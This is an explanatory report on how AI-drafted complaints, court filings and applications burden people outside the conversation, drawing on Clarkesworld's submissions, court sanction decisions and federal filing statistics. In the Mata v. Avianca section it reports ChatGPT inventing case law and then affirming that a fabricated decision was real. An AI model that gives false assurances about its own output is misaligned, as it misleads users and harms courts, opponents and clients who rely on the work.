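# Third-party harms from AI-drafted communications sent on users' behalf

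## How an AI-drafted message can harm people outside the conversation

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to write complaints, court papers, job applications and emails, which they send under their own names. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, and writing is one of its leading uses, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that writing accounts for about 40% of work-related conversations in OpenAI's usage data. Some of this writing reaches people who took no part in the conversation, such as a caseworker, a judge or a neighbour the user accuses of something. Economists use the word externality for a harm or benefit to someone who had no part in the decision that caused it. AI-drafted messages can produce both. They help people with a real grievance put it into words, often people who could never have paid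 for help, but they also take up the time of whoever has to read them.

### From request to reply

In a hypothetical case, a tenant with a broken boiler asks an assistant to write a complaint to the local housing office. The assistant returns two pages that cite housing law and name the property manager who ignored her calls. She may correct the draft, cut it in half or send it as it is, but she is the sender because the message goes out in her name. A caseworker at the office, the recipient, reads the letter, looks up the law and works out whether the office has any power to act. If it does, the caseworker writes to the property manager, who must find the repair records and answer. Other tenants' complaints wait in the meantime. The caseworker, the manager and those other tenants are all third parties, meaning people outside the conversation whom the message affects, whether or not they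 learn that it exists.

The developer, meaning the company that trains the model and offers the assistant, sees only the tenant's request and the draft. Anthropic (2026), the developer of Claude, used such records to sort conversations by what they produced, by the hour of day and by whether they served work, study or private life. Email drafts made up 7% of the work conversations, and business correspondence peaked slightly between ten and eleven in the morning. Those records do not show whether anyone sent the emails or what happened to the people who received them. If the tenant rewrites her letter in a word processor or decides not to send it, the chat looks the same. An agent, an AI system that can send the email itself, leaves a record of the sending but not of what happens to the recipient afterward. Anthropic acknowledged that it had "lacked visibility into Claude's impact outside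 of user sessions", and it responded by surveying Claude users, who are the senders of these messages rather than the recipients.

### False content and load

The tenant's letter can do harm if something in it is false. The assistant may cite a regulation that does not exist, just as AI-drafted court filings have cited nonexistent cases, or it may turn "he never called back" into an allegation of deliberate neglect. The caseworker then spends time searching for the regulation, and the manager has an accusation on file. A more accurate assistant would do less of this harm.

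Even an accurate message creates work for the people who have to deal with it. A truthful letter can still take an hour to read, and a better assistant may add to the total workload because more people will trust it with their complaints. In *Growing Risks for Regulators in the Age of AI* (2026), Kingsley Napley, a British law firm that prepares cases for professional regulators, points out that staff must sift every concern, however spurious, before they can dismiss it. The firm describes its evidence that the volume of concerns is rising as anecdotal.

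AI-drafted messages can add to recipients' workload by being more numerous or longer. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or a reputable outside source had attributed a surge in demand on a public service to AI. About 60% of the cases involved more requests and 90% involved longer or more complex ones, with half showing both. Some letters to German social courts ran to over 4,000 pages, a problem that a cap on the number of letters per person would not address. The collection is better evidence of the forms the added workload takes than of how common it is, because officials notice prose that looks machine-made more readily than a neatly completed form, and some of the services were already getting busier before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

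### Who pays, and in what

The recipient mostly loses the time and money it takes to find out whether a message is true and needs action. If a letter contains twelve legal references, the recipient has to look up all twelve, even if they all turn out to be sound. This checking delays other people in the queue, who may have written their own letters by hand. The message can also damage the reputation of anyone it names, even before anyone has checked it.

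Heavy workloads and false content also make each other worse. *Queue & AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a workplace where people review AI drafts. After a quick look, a reviewer estimates the probability that a draft contains an error, and checks it properly only if that probability passes a threshold. The threshold rises as reviewers' time gets scarcer and falls as the damage from a missed error grows. A backlog therefore delays the work and also leads reviewers to check fewer drafts properly. The model covers an internal workflow, but caseworkers with a backlog of complaints have much the same incentive.

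A less visible harm is that readers lose the information a sender's effort used to convey. Cory Doctorow, on the blog Pluralistic (2023), gave the example of a threatening letter from a lawyer, which works because its expense shows that the sender is angry and has money to spend. Once anyone can generate such a letter for free, it shows only that the sender can type a prompt, so the next person who does hire a lawyer gets less for the fee.

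The best measurements of this loss come from hiring. On Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short jobs, applicants send a brief written proposal along with a price. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs there. Before language models spread, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring because it took effort, and effort predicted who would finish the job. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring stopped predicting success. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), also based on Freelancer, found that employers gave cover letters less weight within six months of the arrival of an AI writing tool.

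Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market without any written signal. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Because the simulation removes the signal completely, it shows the largest effect this one mechanism could have. Employers lost almost nothing, since they also paid lower wages. The loss fell mainly on able applicants, who can be harmed even if they write their own applications without AI.

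### A simple cost model

Whether easier writing does more good than harm depends on who starts to write. Suppose a person sends a message when *p* × *v* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance of success, *v* is what success is worth and *c* is the cost of writing. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) applies this rule to people deciding whether to go to court without a lawyer. The smallest claim worth bringing is then *c* divided by *p*. If writing time falls from five hours to ten minutes, that minimum falls to a thirtieth of what it was. Easier drafting also leads some people to write their own filings instead of hiring a lawyer, so not every new self-written filing adds to the total number of filings.

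People are less calculating than this rule implies, and stigma or dread of dealing with officials keeps many from claiming what they are owed. Schmitz and colleagues argue that the rule describes whole populations better than individuals. They mention a Boston app for requesting municipal services that raised the number of reports by 33% without using AI.

The sender's decision leaves out *r*, the effort of reading, which the recipient spends whether or not the message succeeds. For everyone taken together, a message is worth sending only if *p* × *v* is greater than *c* + *r*.

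To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose a housing office pays staff for 100 hours of reading a month at £30 an hour, and each complaint takes an hour to read. Tenants value their time at £20 an hour, so a letter that takes five hours costs £100 to write. Each month, 80 tenants have a strong claim, with a 60% chance of winning something worth £400. Another 40 have a small claim that is equally likely to succeed but worth only £150, and 180 have a weak claim that is worth £400 but has only a 5% chance of success.

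When writing a letter costs a tenant £100 worth of time, only tenants with strong claims write, because their expected gain is £240, compared with £90 for a small claim and £20 for a weak one. When an AI assistant cuts the writing to ten minutes, or £3.33 worth of time, tenants with small and weak claims write too.

| Each month (invented figures) | Five hours to write | Ten minutes, same staff | Ten minutes, three times the staff |
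|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints sent | 80 | 300 | 300 |
| Average chance of success | 60% | 27% | 27% |
| Complaints read | 80 | 100 | 300 |
| Complaints upheld | 48 | 27 | 81 |
| Added to the backlog | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Value of upheld complaints | £19,200 | £8,800 | £26,400 |
| Cost of writing | £8,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Cost of staff | £3,000 | £3,000 | £9,000 |
| Net benefit | £8,200 | £4,800 | £16,400 |

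The average merit of complaints drops by more than half, although no individual claim has become weaker. If the office keeps the same staff and reads complaints in order of arrival, it upholds fewer of them, because staff spend time on weak claims that they would otherwise have spent on strong ones. After six months, a new complaint has 1,200 others ahead of it and will wait a year. The table does not account for the harm this delay causes.

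With three times the staff, the net benefit doubles. Most of the improvement comes from the 80 tenants who always wrote, who now save nearly five hours each. The small claims also contribute. These are good claims that previously went unsent because writing them took too much work. Each is worth £90 on average and costs about £33 to write and read. A weak claim is worth £20 to its sender but costs the office £30, so sending it makes sense for the sender but causes a loss overall. Honest advice about the odds would not deter the sender, since an expected £20 is well worth ten minutes' work.

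A £30 fee would stop it by deterring the weak claims while leaving the small ones worth making. The net benefit would rise to £18,800, provided the office paid for the 20 extra hours of reading. This is the textbook answer to an externality, but it assumes that every tenant has £30 to spare. Schmitz and colleagues warn that fees and similar obstacles mostly deter people who are poorer or less at ease with digital services, who are also the most likely to have gone unheard before. In many places the law forbids charging for a welfare application.

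The example overstates the net benefit of the letters in two ways. It leaves out the burden on property managers, who have to answer whatever the office takes up, and it counts every award as new value, although some of the money only moves from one party to another. The outcome also depends heavily on whether the recipient can expand its capacity. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, observe that a magazine can hire more editors, while a US federal court cannot easily get more of a judge's time.

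### An early instance: Clarkesworld

Shah and Levy were referring to *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that accepts stories from anyone. In February 2023 its editor, Neil Clarke, saw a growing number of machine-written submissions. Clarke wrote in *A Concerning Trend* (2023) that he had banned the authors of 38% of that month's submissions. On 20 February, after more than fifty submissions arrived before noon, he stopped accepting new ones. By then the magazine had received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones that month, according to NPR Illinois' *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (2023).

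The magazine reopened in March 2023, but the problem continued. *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (Clarke, 2026) reports 14,805 submissions in 2025, about 130 more a month than the year before. Stories that looked AI-assisted, but not clearly enough to justify a ban, also rose by about 130 a month. An automated check now moves suspicious stories into a separate queue, which Clarke reads alone. In a May 2025 blog post, Clarke said this added substantial work but was necessary to stay open to unknown writers. When the check wrongly flags a story, its author waits between a few hours and a couple of weeks longer. The magazine has bought and published some of these stories.

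Deliberate fraud and bulk spam are a separate problem from the tenant's letter. A fraudster means to deceive and a spammer does not care who has to read the messages, whereas the tenant believes what she sends and wants an answer. Clarke called the machine-written story submissions spam, yet credited the people behind them with "an honest interest in being published", though without doing the work. Public services see the same mixture. Most of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues gathered involve ordinary people acting in good faith, but some involve AI-generated medical certificates in support of disability claims. Some litigants also file one hopeless claim after another, though they have every right to file each one.

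In *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders distinguish acceptable from unacceptable uses of AI writing by whether they deceive. A job seeker who has AI polish a CV is getting help that the wealthy have always bought, but one who has it invent experience is cheating. Likewise, a citizen can acceptably use AI to write to a legislator, but a lobbyist can't use it to send a hundred letters under a hundred names. The distinction is sound, but it depends on facts about the sender that a recipient who has only one letter usually cannot see.

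Many recipients resort to an AI-text detector, software that estimates from the wording alone whether a machine wrote a text. The typical error that harms innocent people is the false positive, in which the detector flags human writing as AI. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, asks what a verdict of "98% AI-generated" means: the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks machine-made. Schnell recounts an earlier test by Weixin Liang and colleagues, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of 91 essays by people writing English as a foreign language. After the essays had received some AI assistance, the rate fell to 11.6%. Newer tools can do far better. The detector that Shah and Levy ran on court complaints gave one false positive in 800 documents from before the AI period. But the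 false positive rate also depends on what counts as AI-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two detectors on essays from before ChatGPT and found very few false positives for the label "AI", but far more when "mixed" verdicts were also counted. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) likewise found high false positive rates under some definitions of AI-written text, even for a detector trained to avoid false positives. A housing office should expect to receive partly assisted writing, and even a correct flag would not help the caseworker determine whether the boiler is broken.

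## Court decisions on fabricated citations

A court can check whether a cited case exists, whereas a housing office cannot tell from a letter whether a boiler is broken. When someone files a fabricated citation (a reference to a case, quotation or source that does not exist), the judge often writes a decision explaining who drafted it, who discovered the problem and who has to pay. These decisions contain some of the most detailed accounts of how false content in AI-drafted documents harms other people, but they are much less useful for estimating how often this happens.

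### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airline liability. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. His firm did not subscribe to Westlaw or LexisNexis, the main databases of US case law, and its research service gave him only limited access to federal decisions. He used ChatGPT instead, which he took to be "like a super search engine", according to Judge P. Kevin Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023).

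Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. It gave a general answer that favoured his side but cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, for specific holdings and for more cases, and ChatGPT produced summaries and excerpts of decisions that no court had issued. He put them into a brief. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed it. LoDuca had checked the style but none of the cases.

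Two weeks after the filing on 1 March 2023, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases it cited. They named seven of them and said that the few real cases did not support Mata's argument. The judge could not find the missing cases either and ordered Mata's lawyer, LoDuca, to produce copies. In April, Mata's lawyers submitted more text from ChatGPT. One supposed appeal decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, began as a claim over one man's death and turned into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. It also cited several other nonexistent cases. The clerk of the appeals court confirmed that the court had never issued the decision. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it had answered that it was.

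The lawyers did not admit what had happened until 25 May. Castel found that they had acted in bad faith, mainly because of what they did after Avianca challenged the cases, and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had told the truth in March. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge falsely named as an author of the fake opinions. The penalty went to the court, and Avianca's lawyers had not asked for their fees, so their side was not reimbursed for the work of exposing the fakes.

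Castel listed several harms besides wasted time. A client may lose arguments that real cases would have supported. Fake opinions may harm judges and companies by attributing invented rulings and conduct to them, and a future litigant might defy a real ruling by pretending to doubt that it is genuine. Even the lawyers who defended Schwartz and his firm accidentally included three of the invented cases in their own list of authorities, though they caught the mistake themselves.

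### Charlotin's database

*Mata* was the first case of this kind to attract wide attention, but other courts had already encountered the problem. Eight days before the *Mata* decision, a Maine court dismissed a complaint that cited fabricated cases, filed by a litigant without a lawyer. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin, includes both decisions. He started it in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations, false material that a language model presents as real, were actually a problem for courts.

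Charlotin's database includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material and discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference. An opponent's allegation is not normally enough, although Charlotin makes some exceptions, which he describes as a judgment call. Each row lists the case, the court, the date, who used the AI, the tool if anyone identified it, the number and kind of errors, the outcome and any monetary penalty. The database omits fake citations that no court linked to AI and fabrications that nobody noticed. It has no column for the hours that opponents or court staff spent checking.

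The database grew from 149 decisions in June 2025 to 690 that December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025). It reached 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November, when Robert interviewed Charlotin for the ABA Journal (*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

The best breakdown comes from Vaquill, a legal data company that downloaded Charlotin's whole database on 12 October 2026. Of the 2,184 decisions it then held, 1,492 came from the United States and the rest from dozens of other countries. Charlotin finds US court records easier to get, so this gap is weak evidence of how American litigants behave. Of the US decisions, 885 involved self-represented litigants and 587 involved lawyers. The lawyer cases numbered 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

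The steep rise could mean that more people were filing unchecked AI drafts, or that judges and opponents had started looking for them. eDiscovery Today doubted that better detection explained it, asking why nobody had since identified more cases from 2023 and 2024. But if a judge missed a fake case in 2024, there is no decision about it to find later, so the database cannot be used to distinguish between the two explanations. Self-represented filings have also increased, which would raise the count even if each filing were as reliable as before.

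The number of decisions has recently started to fall. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. Part of it comes from delays in adding decisions to the database, which grew by 150 decisions between 10 October and 23 November, at least 33 of them from before October. Even so, at the rate up to 23 November, the fourth quarter would have only about 200 decisions, and late additions would have to nearly double that to match the third quarter.

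A harder problem is that the database contains only failures, so it cannot show how often AI-assisted briefs contain fabricated citations. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by the legal software company Clio, compared about 955 documented US cases with roughly 40 million US cases filed since January 2023, a rate of one in 41,000. Clio acknowledges that the true rate is almost certainly higher because some false citations go unnoticed. The 40 million also include many cases in which nobody used AI or filed a brief citing any law. A more useful rate would be the share of AI-assisted briefs that contain a fabricated citation, which would also account for people who used AI to write a sound one.

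Judges also miss some fabricated citations. In 2025, a Georgia appeals court threw out a trial judge's order in favor of someone who appeared to have relied on fake AI-generated cases, as Belanger (2025) reported in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*. It seems to have been the first known ruling of its kind. If nobody had appealed, the other party would have lost and the case would not have been recorded in the database.

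### Which lawyers get caught

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn (2025) used the database to find out which American lawyers these decisions concern. She read the court orders in 114 cases from June 2023 to early October 2025 and looked up the size of each firm involved. Of the 129 firms and government offices she counted, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defendants' lawyers in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved some version of ChatGPT.

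Small firms may be more prone to this trouble because they have fewer colleagues to check a draft and, like Schwartz's firm, may lack a full research subscription. But Pfefferkorn's figures describe lawyers who got caught, and she does not compare them with small firms' share of all lawsuits. A small plaintiff's firm that sues an insurer or a large employer may also face opponents who can afford to look up every citation, so its mistakes would be caught more often than similar ones in a dispute between two overworked lawyers. Her sample also includes large firms, two of which have more than a thousand lawyers each.

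The same download contained 160 US cases involving self-represented litigants, which Pfefferkorn left out of her analysis. She was not surprised that people who cannot afford a lawyer depend on cheap AI tools, but she called it a scandal that the tools had failed so many of them. These litigants sent the false content, and many of them were also harmed by it. Suits against the developers raise the separate question of who should be held responsible for that content.

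### Who pays for the checking

Because lawyers usually bill by the hour, the amount a court orders one side to pay for the other's fees is a rare measure of checking cost, which is what a recipient spends to verify a message. The table below draws mainly on Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker*, which summarises 19 US orders. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* is the source for the last row.

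| Order | Fines and court costs | Paid to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, New York, June 2023 | $5,000 | Nothing |
| *Lacey v. State Farm*, California, May 2025 | $26,100 for the court-appointed special master | $5,000 |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, December 2025 and March 2026 | $15,500 | $94,704 |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit, February 2026 | $2,500 | Nothing |
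| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, Mississippi, June 2026 | $8,000 from four lawyers | None listed |
| New York federal order, October 2026 | Not reported | Nearly $39,000 |

The large fee awards overstate the cost of looking up citations because they can also cover the later dispute over how to respond to the fabrications. In *Couvrette*, the lawyers filed three briefs containing 15 invented cases and false quotations attributed to eight real authorities. The judge set the penalty at $500 per invented case and $1,000 per false quotation, and the fees were six times the total penalty. A Florida case, *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*, ended in fee awards of about $85,568.

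Collecting the money can take further work. According to Law360, the New York judge noted that the lawyer had given the "runaround" to the people who uncovered his false citations when they tried to collect from him directly.

Most opponents receive no compensation. In fifty consecutive entries dated 9 to 23 January 2026, Charlotin recorded only two orders to pay costs and three other monetary sanctions. Twenty-one of the fifty included a warning, 16 of them to self-represented litigants. Leniency makes sense when a litigant had no lawyer and believed what the chatbot produced, but the opponent still has to pay for the hours of checking. Courts sometimes shift that cost. In 2025, a federal court in Mississippi ordered a self-represented litigant to pay what it had cost Amazon to respond to fabricated citations.

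Judges check some citations themselves. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026) and two colleagues on the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in one reply brief. The lawyer first said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, and later named several free websites. The court went through those sites' summaries of every case in the brief and found none of the false quotations. It concluded that AI had written most or all of the brief and that the lawyer had checked nothing. Elrod wrote that the $2,500 sanction would probably have been smaller if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. The money went to the clerk of the court, and no one estimated the value of the judges' time.

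Adversarial courts rely heavily on each side to find weaknesses in the other's argument. That safeguard failed in *Withers*, a dispute over legal fees in which lawyers for both sides cited invented cases. According to Vaquill, the plaintiff's lawyer used AI to draft and the city's lawyer used it for research, and neither verified the results. The judge barred both from the district for two years. He also disqualified two local lawyers who had not reviewed their co-counsel's filings.

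Sanctions do not always change behaviour. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court punished a lawyer who had promised not to cite made-up cases again. A justice pointed out that, after making this promise, the lawyer cited nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence" (Scientific American, *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*).

### Harm to clients and judges

When a lawyer files an AI-drafted brief, the client is also a third party and may never have seen the document. The consequences can be worse for the client than for the lawyer. In *Couvrette*, the judge dismissed the clients' claims with prejudice, which bars the clients from bringing them again. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce case, Nebraska's Supreme Court struck a brief and dismissed the appeal. The court did not decide whether AI had produced the brief's fictitious authorities, so the case is stronger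 evidence that fabricated citations can harm a client than that AI can.

In criminal cases, a client's liberty may be at stake. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose filing in a murder appeal included police testimony invented by ChatGPT, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Invented testimony is harder to dismiss as a technical mistake than a wrong case number, because it attributes false statements to a real witness. In *United States v. Farris*, a federal appeals court removed a court-appointed defence lawyer and refused to pay him for the appeal after he filed two AI-drafted briefs with invented quotations.

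Lawyers sometimes file fabricated material in support of good claims. The plaintiffs in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, won even though their lawyer had filed false quotations. In *Fletcher*, the lawyer with the 16 fabricated quotations was appealing about $33,000 in sanctions against a colleague and his firm, and the court had already set those sanctions aside. Dismissing a case because of its citations may therefore punish someone with a good claim for their lawyer's mistake.

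The harm to judges is real but harder to measure. The fake *Varghese* decision named three sitting federal judges, one of whom, Patrick Higginbotham, belonged to a different appeals court. Elrod, his colleague, mentioned his appearance in the fake case almost three years later. Castel compared the fake opinions with forging a judge's signature, a federal crime, but concluded that the lawyers had not broken that law because the opinions had no signature or seal. He described the damage to judges' reputations as potential. Neither he nor Elrod reported that anyone had believed the judges wrote the fake rulings.

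### From invented cases to false quotations

Elrod wrote that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations from real cases, or false statements about what those cases decided. These errors take longer to check than invented cases, most of which can be exposed by typing the citation into a database. To expose a false quotation, someone has to open the decision and search for the words. If a lawyer has cited a real case for something it does not support, someone has to read and understand the case. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that such a citation will pass a search in KeyCite, a standard tool for checking legal authorities, and may survive a quick skim because the case concerns a related area of law.

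A reader in a hurry is less likely to check a brief full of familiar case names, because it seems safe, as the *Queue & AI* model would predict. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal, 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated, although most of the cases existed. The lawyer had written the first drafts himself, used ChatGPT to "enhance" them and run the result through other AI tools to look for errors. He had not read the enhanced version before filing it.

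Legal research products reduce the risk of invented cases by searching a collection of real documents and having a model write an answer from the results. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that still found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for such tools. Those rates predate the newest models, and they measure errors in answers to research questions, not the share of finished briefs that contain errors. But they show that access to real cases does not guarantee an accurate account of them. The lawyer in *Farris* had used CoCounsel, which Westlaw's owner sells to lawyers. His briefs cited only real cases, but they contained three fabricated quotations and misstated what two of the cases decided.

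False statements about real cases can also remain in a brief after it is corrected. In *Leiske*, described in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a corrected brief. He had removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, so the defendants had to write to the court again. The lawyer chaired the AI subcommittee at his large firm, which required an experienced lawyer to review AI output. More than 200 employees had completed the firm's AI ethics training. The judge ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 to the court but did not penalize the firm.

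It is hard to tell how far the errors have shifted. Charlotin recorded at least one invented case in 47 of the fifty January 2026 entries. The other three involved only false quotations or other errors. Invented cases may still have been by far the most common problem, or they may have been the errors that courts noticed. The number of decisions about hallucinations fell later in 2026, which could reflect better models or a shift towards errors that opponents and judges are less likely to find.

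## What filing statistics show about the courts' workload

Court records include every filing, even the AI-drafted ones with sound citations that never enter Charlotin's database, but they do not show who used AI. In March 2026, Shah and Levy combined records of more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases with 46 million docket entries, each of which records one event in a case, such as a motion, a response or an order. They found that people without lawyers now bring far more cases and that each case produces more entries. It is harder to establish how much of this AI caused, and people disagree about whether the extra work is a burden.

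### More people suing without a lawyer

In most years from 2005 to 2022, about 11% of federal civil cases involved a self-represented litigant. (Years are fiscal years ending 30 September.) The share was 11.4% in 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year before AI to 41,490 in 2025. Lawyers filed no fewer cases than before, so people dropping their lawyers cannot explain most of the rise unless new clients replaced those who left.

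These figures leave out prisoners' petitions and one unusual district. U.S. Courts' *Table C-13* (2025) lists 54,675 self-represented cases for 2024, including 23,197 from Northern Florida. U.S. Courts counted 41,788 nationally the year after. Without Northern Florida, self-represented litigation rose by about a third, although the national total fell by almost a quarter. Shah and Levy had good reason to exclude the district. A mass filing there once added 196,000 self-represented cases in a single year, and organised filings of that kind reveal little about how individuals decide to sue.

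Plaintiffs without lawyers accounted for nearly all the growth. Cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer rose from an average of 19,705 a year in 2015 through 2022 to 39,167 in 2025, while cases in which only the defendant lacked one fell from 4,650 to 3,896. In all but six states, the 2025 count exceeded the highest annual count before AI.

Vermont is the clearest example of how AI can produce new cases. Its federal court used to receive about 45 self-represented cases a year, and in 2024 it received 1,121. In nearly all the new cases, petitioners asked the court to make the immigration agency decide a delayed application. Online groups had shared instructions for filing there because the court was fast. In one widely read Reddit post, a user advised having Microsoft Copilot draft the petition and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check it. Each petitioner had a real application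 pending and a specific complaint about the delay. But Vermont added less than half a percentage point to the national share, so it can't account for the rise elsewhere.

### What the 158% measures

Shah and Levy also counted the docket entries in the first 180 days of each case, using the 54 of 94 federal districts that publish complete docket data. For self-represented cases filed between April and June 2025, the number of entries per court was 158% above its pre-AI average. That figure includes growth in the number of cases, although 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* presented it as growth in activity within cases, on top of the growth in their number. Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, which means the number of cases per court rose by about 87% (1.38 × 1.87 ≈ 2.58). In proportional terms, roughly two-thirds of the growth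 came from more cases and one-third from more entries per case.

Shah and Levy then split 86 types of case into two groups, according to how often people represented themselves before AI. The "simple" group includes civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, where much of the early work is describing what happened, often in a format for which courts provide templates. The "complex" group includes patents, product liability and insurance. The self-represented share rose sharply in the simple group and barely changed in the complex one. Shah and Levy take this as a sign of AI use, since a chatbot can draft a formulaic complaint but cannot conduct a patent trial.

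The table uses their docket figures for both groups. The last column follows from the other two.

| Self-represented cases, before AI to April–June 2025 | Entries per case | Entries per court | Implied number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16.9 to 23.3 (+38%) | +158% | +87% |
| Simple types | 16.4 to 24.3 (+48%) | +179% | +88% |
| Complex types | 19.0 to 19.2 (+1%) | +82% | +80% |

The number of self-represented cases grew by almost as large a factor in the complex group as in the simple one. Their share rose by fewer percentage points in the complex group because it started so low. Doubling a 4% share adds only four points, compared with twenty for a 20% share. Vermont's immigration cases, which fall in the complex group, may account for some of this growth. Even so, the filing counts are weaker evidence of AI's influence than the chart of shares suggests. Entries per case are stronger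 evidence, because they rose only in the simple group.

The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare*, citing the New York Times, describes a Minnesota man who sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge after a divorce. The court dismissed his handwritten complaint within a month for lack of jurisdiction. Three months later he sued again with the help of ChatGPT and Claude, and added 50 further filings. Court staff had to read and catalogue each one before Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case in a 14-page ruling. Schiltz told the New York Times that he saw the trend as "an existential threat to the federal courts".

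Docket entries are a crude measure of work, since a one-line scheduling order counts the same as a 14-page ruling. In *(Un)Changing Rates of Pro Se Litigation in Federal Court* (2020), Gough and Taylor Poppe instead weighted each case by how much of a judge's time its type usually takes. Between 1999 and 2018, self-represented cases, including prisoners' petitions, made up 28% of filings but only about 23% of the workload. The weights leave out any extra time a judge spends working out what someone without a lawyer is trying to argue. Neither measure records the hours judges actually spent.

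Some of the work continues on appeal. U.S. Courts' *Table B-19* shows that self-represented appeals in private civil cases rose 28% in 2025, from 4,237 to 5,430.

### How the cases ended

It is hard to compare how long recent and older cases take because many recent cases have not ended. Suppose half of all cases take six months and half take 18, and the records stop on 31 December 2025. Cases filed in 2020 have all ended, after 12 months on average. Of the cases filed in March 2025, only those that took six months have ended, so the average for completed cases is six months. The courts would appear to be twice as fast even though their speed had not changed.

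Shah and Levy correct for this by giving every case the same amount of time to finish. They choose a window *W*, usually 180 days, and drop every case filed less than *W* days before the records stop. They then work out the share of the remaining cases that ended within *t* days of filing, where *t* is no longer than *W*:

*G*(*t*; *W*) = (number of cases with *R* ≥ *W* and *T* ≤ *t*) ÷ (number of cases with *R* ≥ *W*)

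Here *R* is the time from filing to the end of the records, and *T* is how long the case lasted. The comparison of outcomes uses the same window and includes only cases that ended within it. A longer window would include slower cases but exclude the newest ones, in which AI use should be highest. Shah and Levy therefore repeated the analysis with windows of 90, 270 and 365 days.

With this correction, self-represented cases from 2023 to 2025 ended about as quickly as those from 2015 to 2019. Of those that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% after. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23% and outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, while wins stayed below 1%.

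In the hypothetical housing office, easier drafting cut the average merit of complaints by more than half. The court outcome data show no comparable drop. Perhaps the difficulty of drafting had kept out many people with claims as good as anyone else's. But the data might also miss a decline, because wins are too rare to reveal much, the stronger claims may take longer than six months to resolve, and Gough and Taylor Poppe warn that the official codes distinguish outcomes only crudely.

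The percentages of cases settled and dismissed stayed stable as the number of cases grew, so both settlements and dismissals increased. Settlements within six months rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. This is probably the best available measure of what senders gained, although the records do not show what each settlement was worth. Dismissals rose from about 1,200 a quarter to more than 2,500. Some of those cases ended before the defendant had to answer, while in others the defendant paid a lawyer to respond to a claim that failed.

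### Looking for AI in the complaints

Outside Vermont, the figures so far don't show whether AI wrote any particular document. To look for AI-written complaints, Shah and Levy randomly sampled 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran all 1,600 through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It flagged 1% of the complaints from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026.

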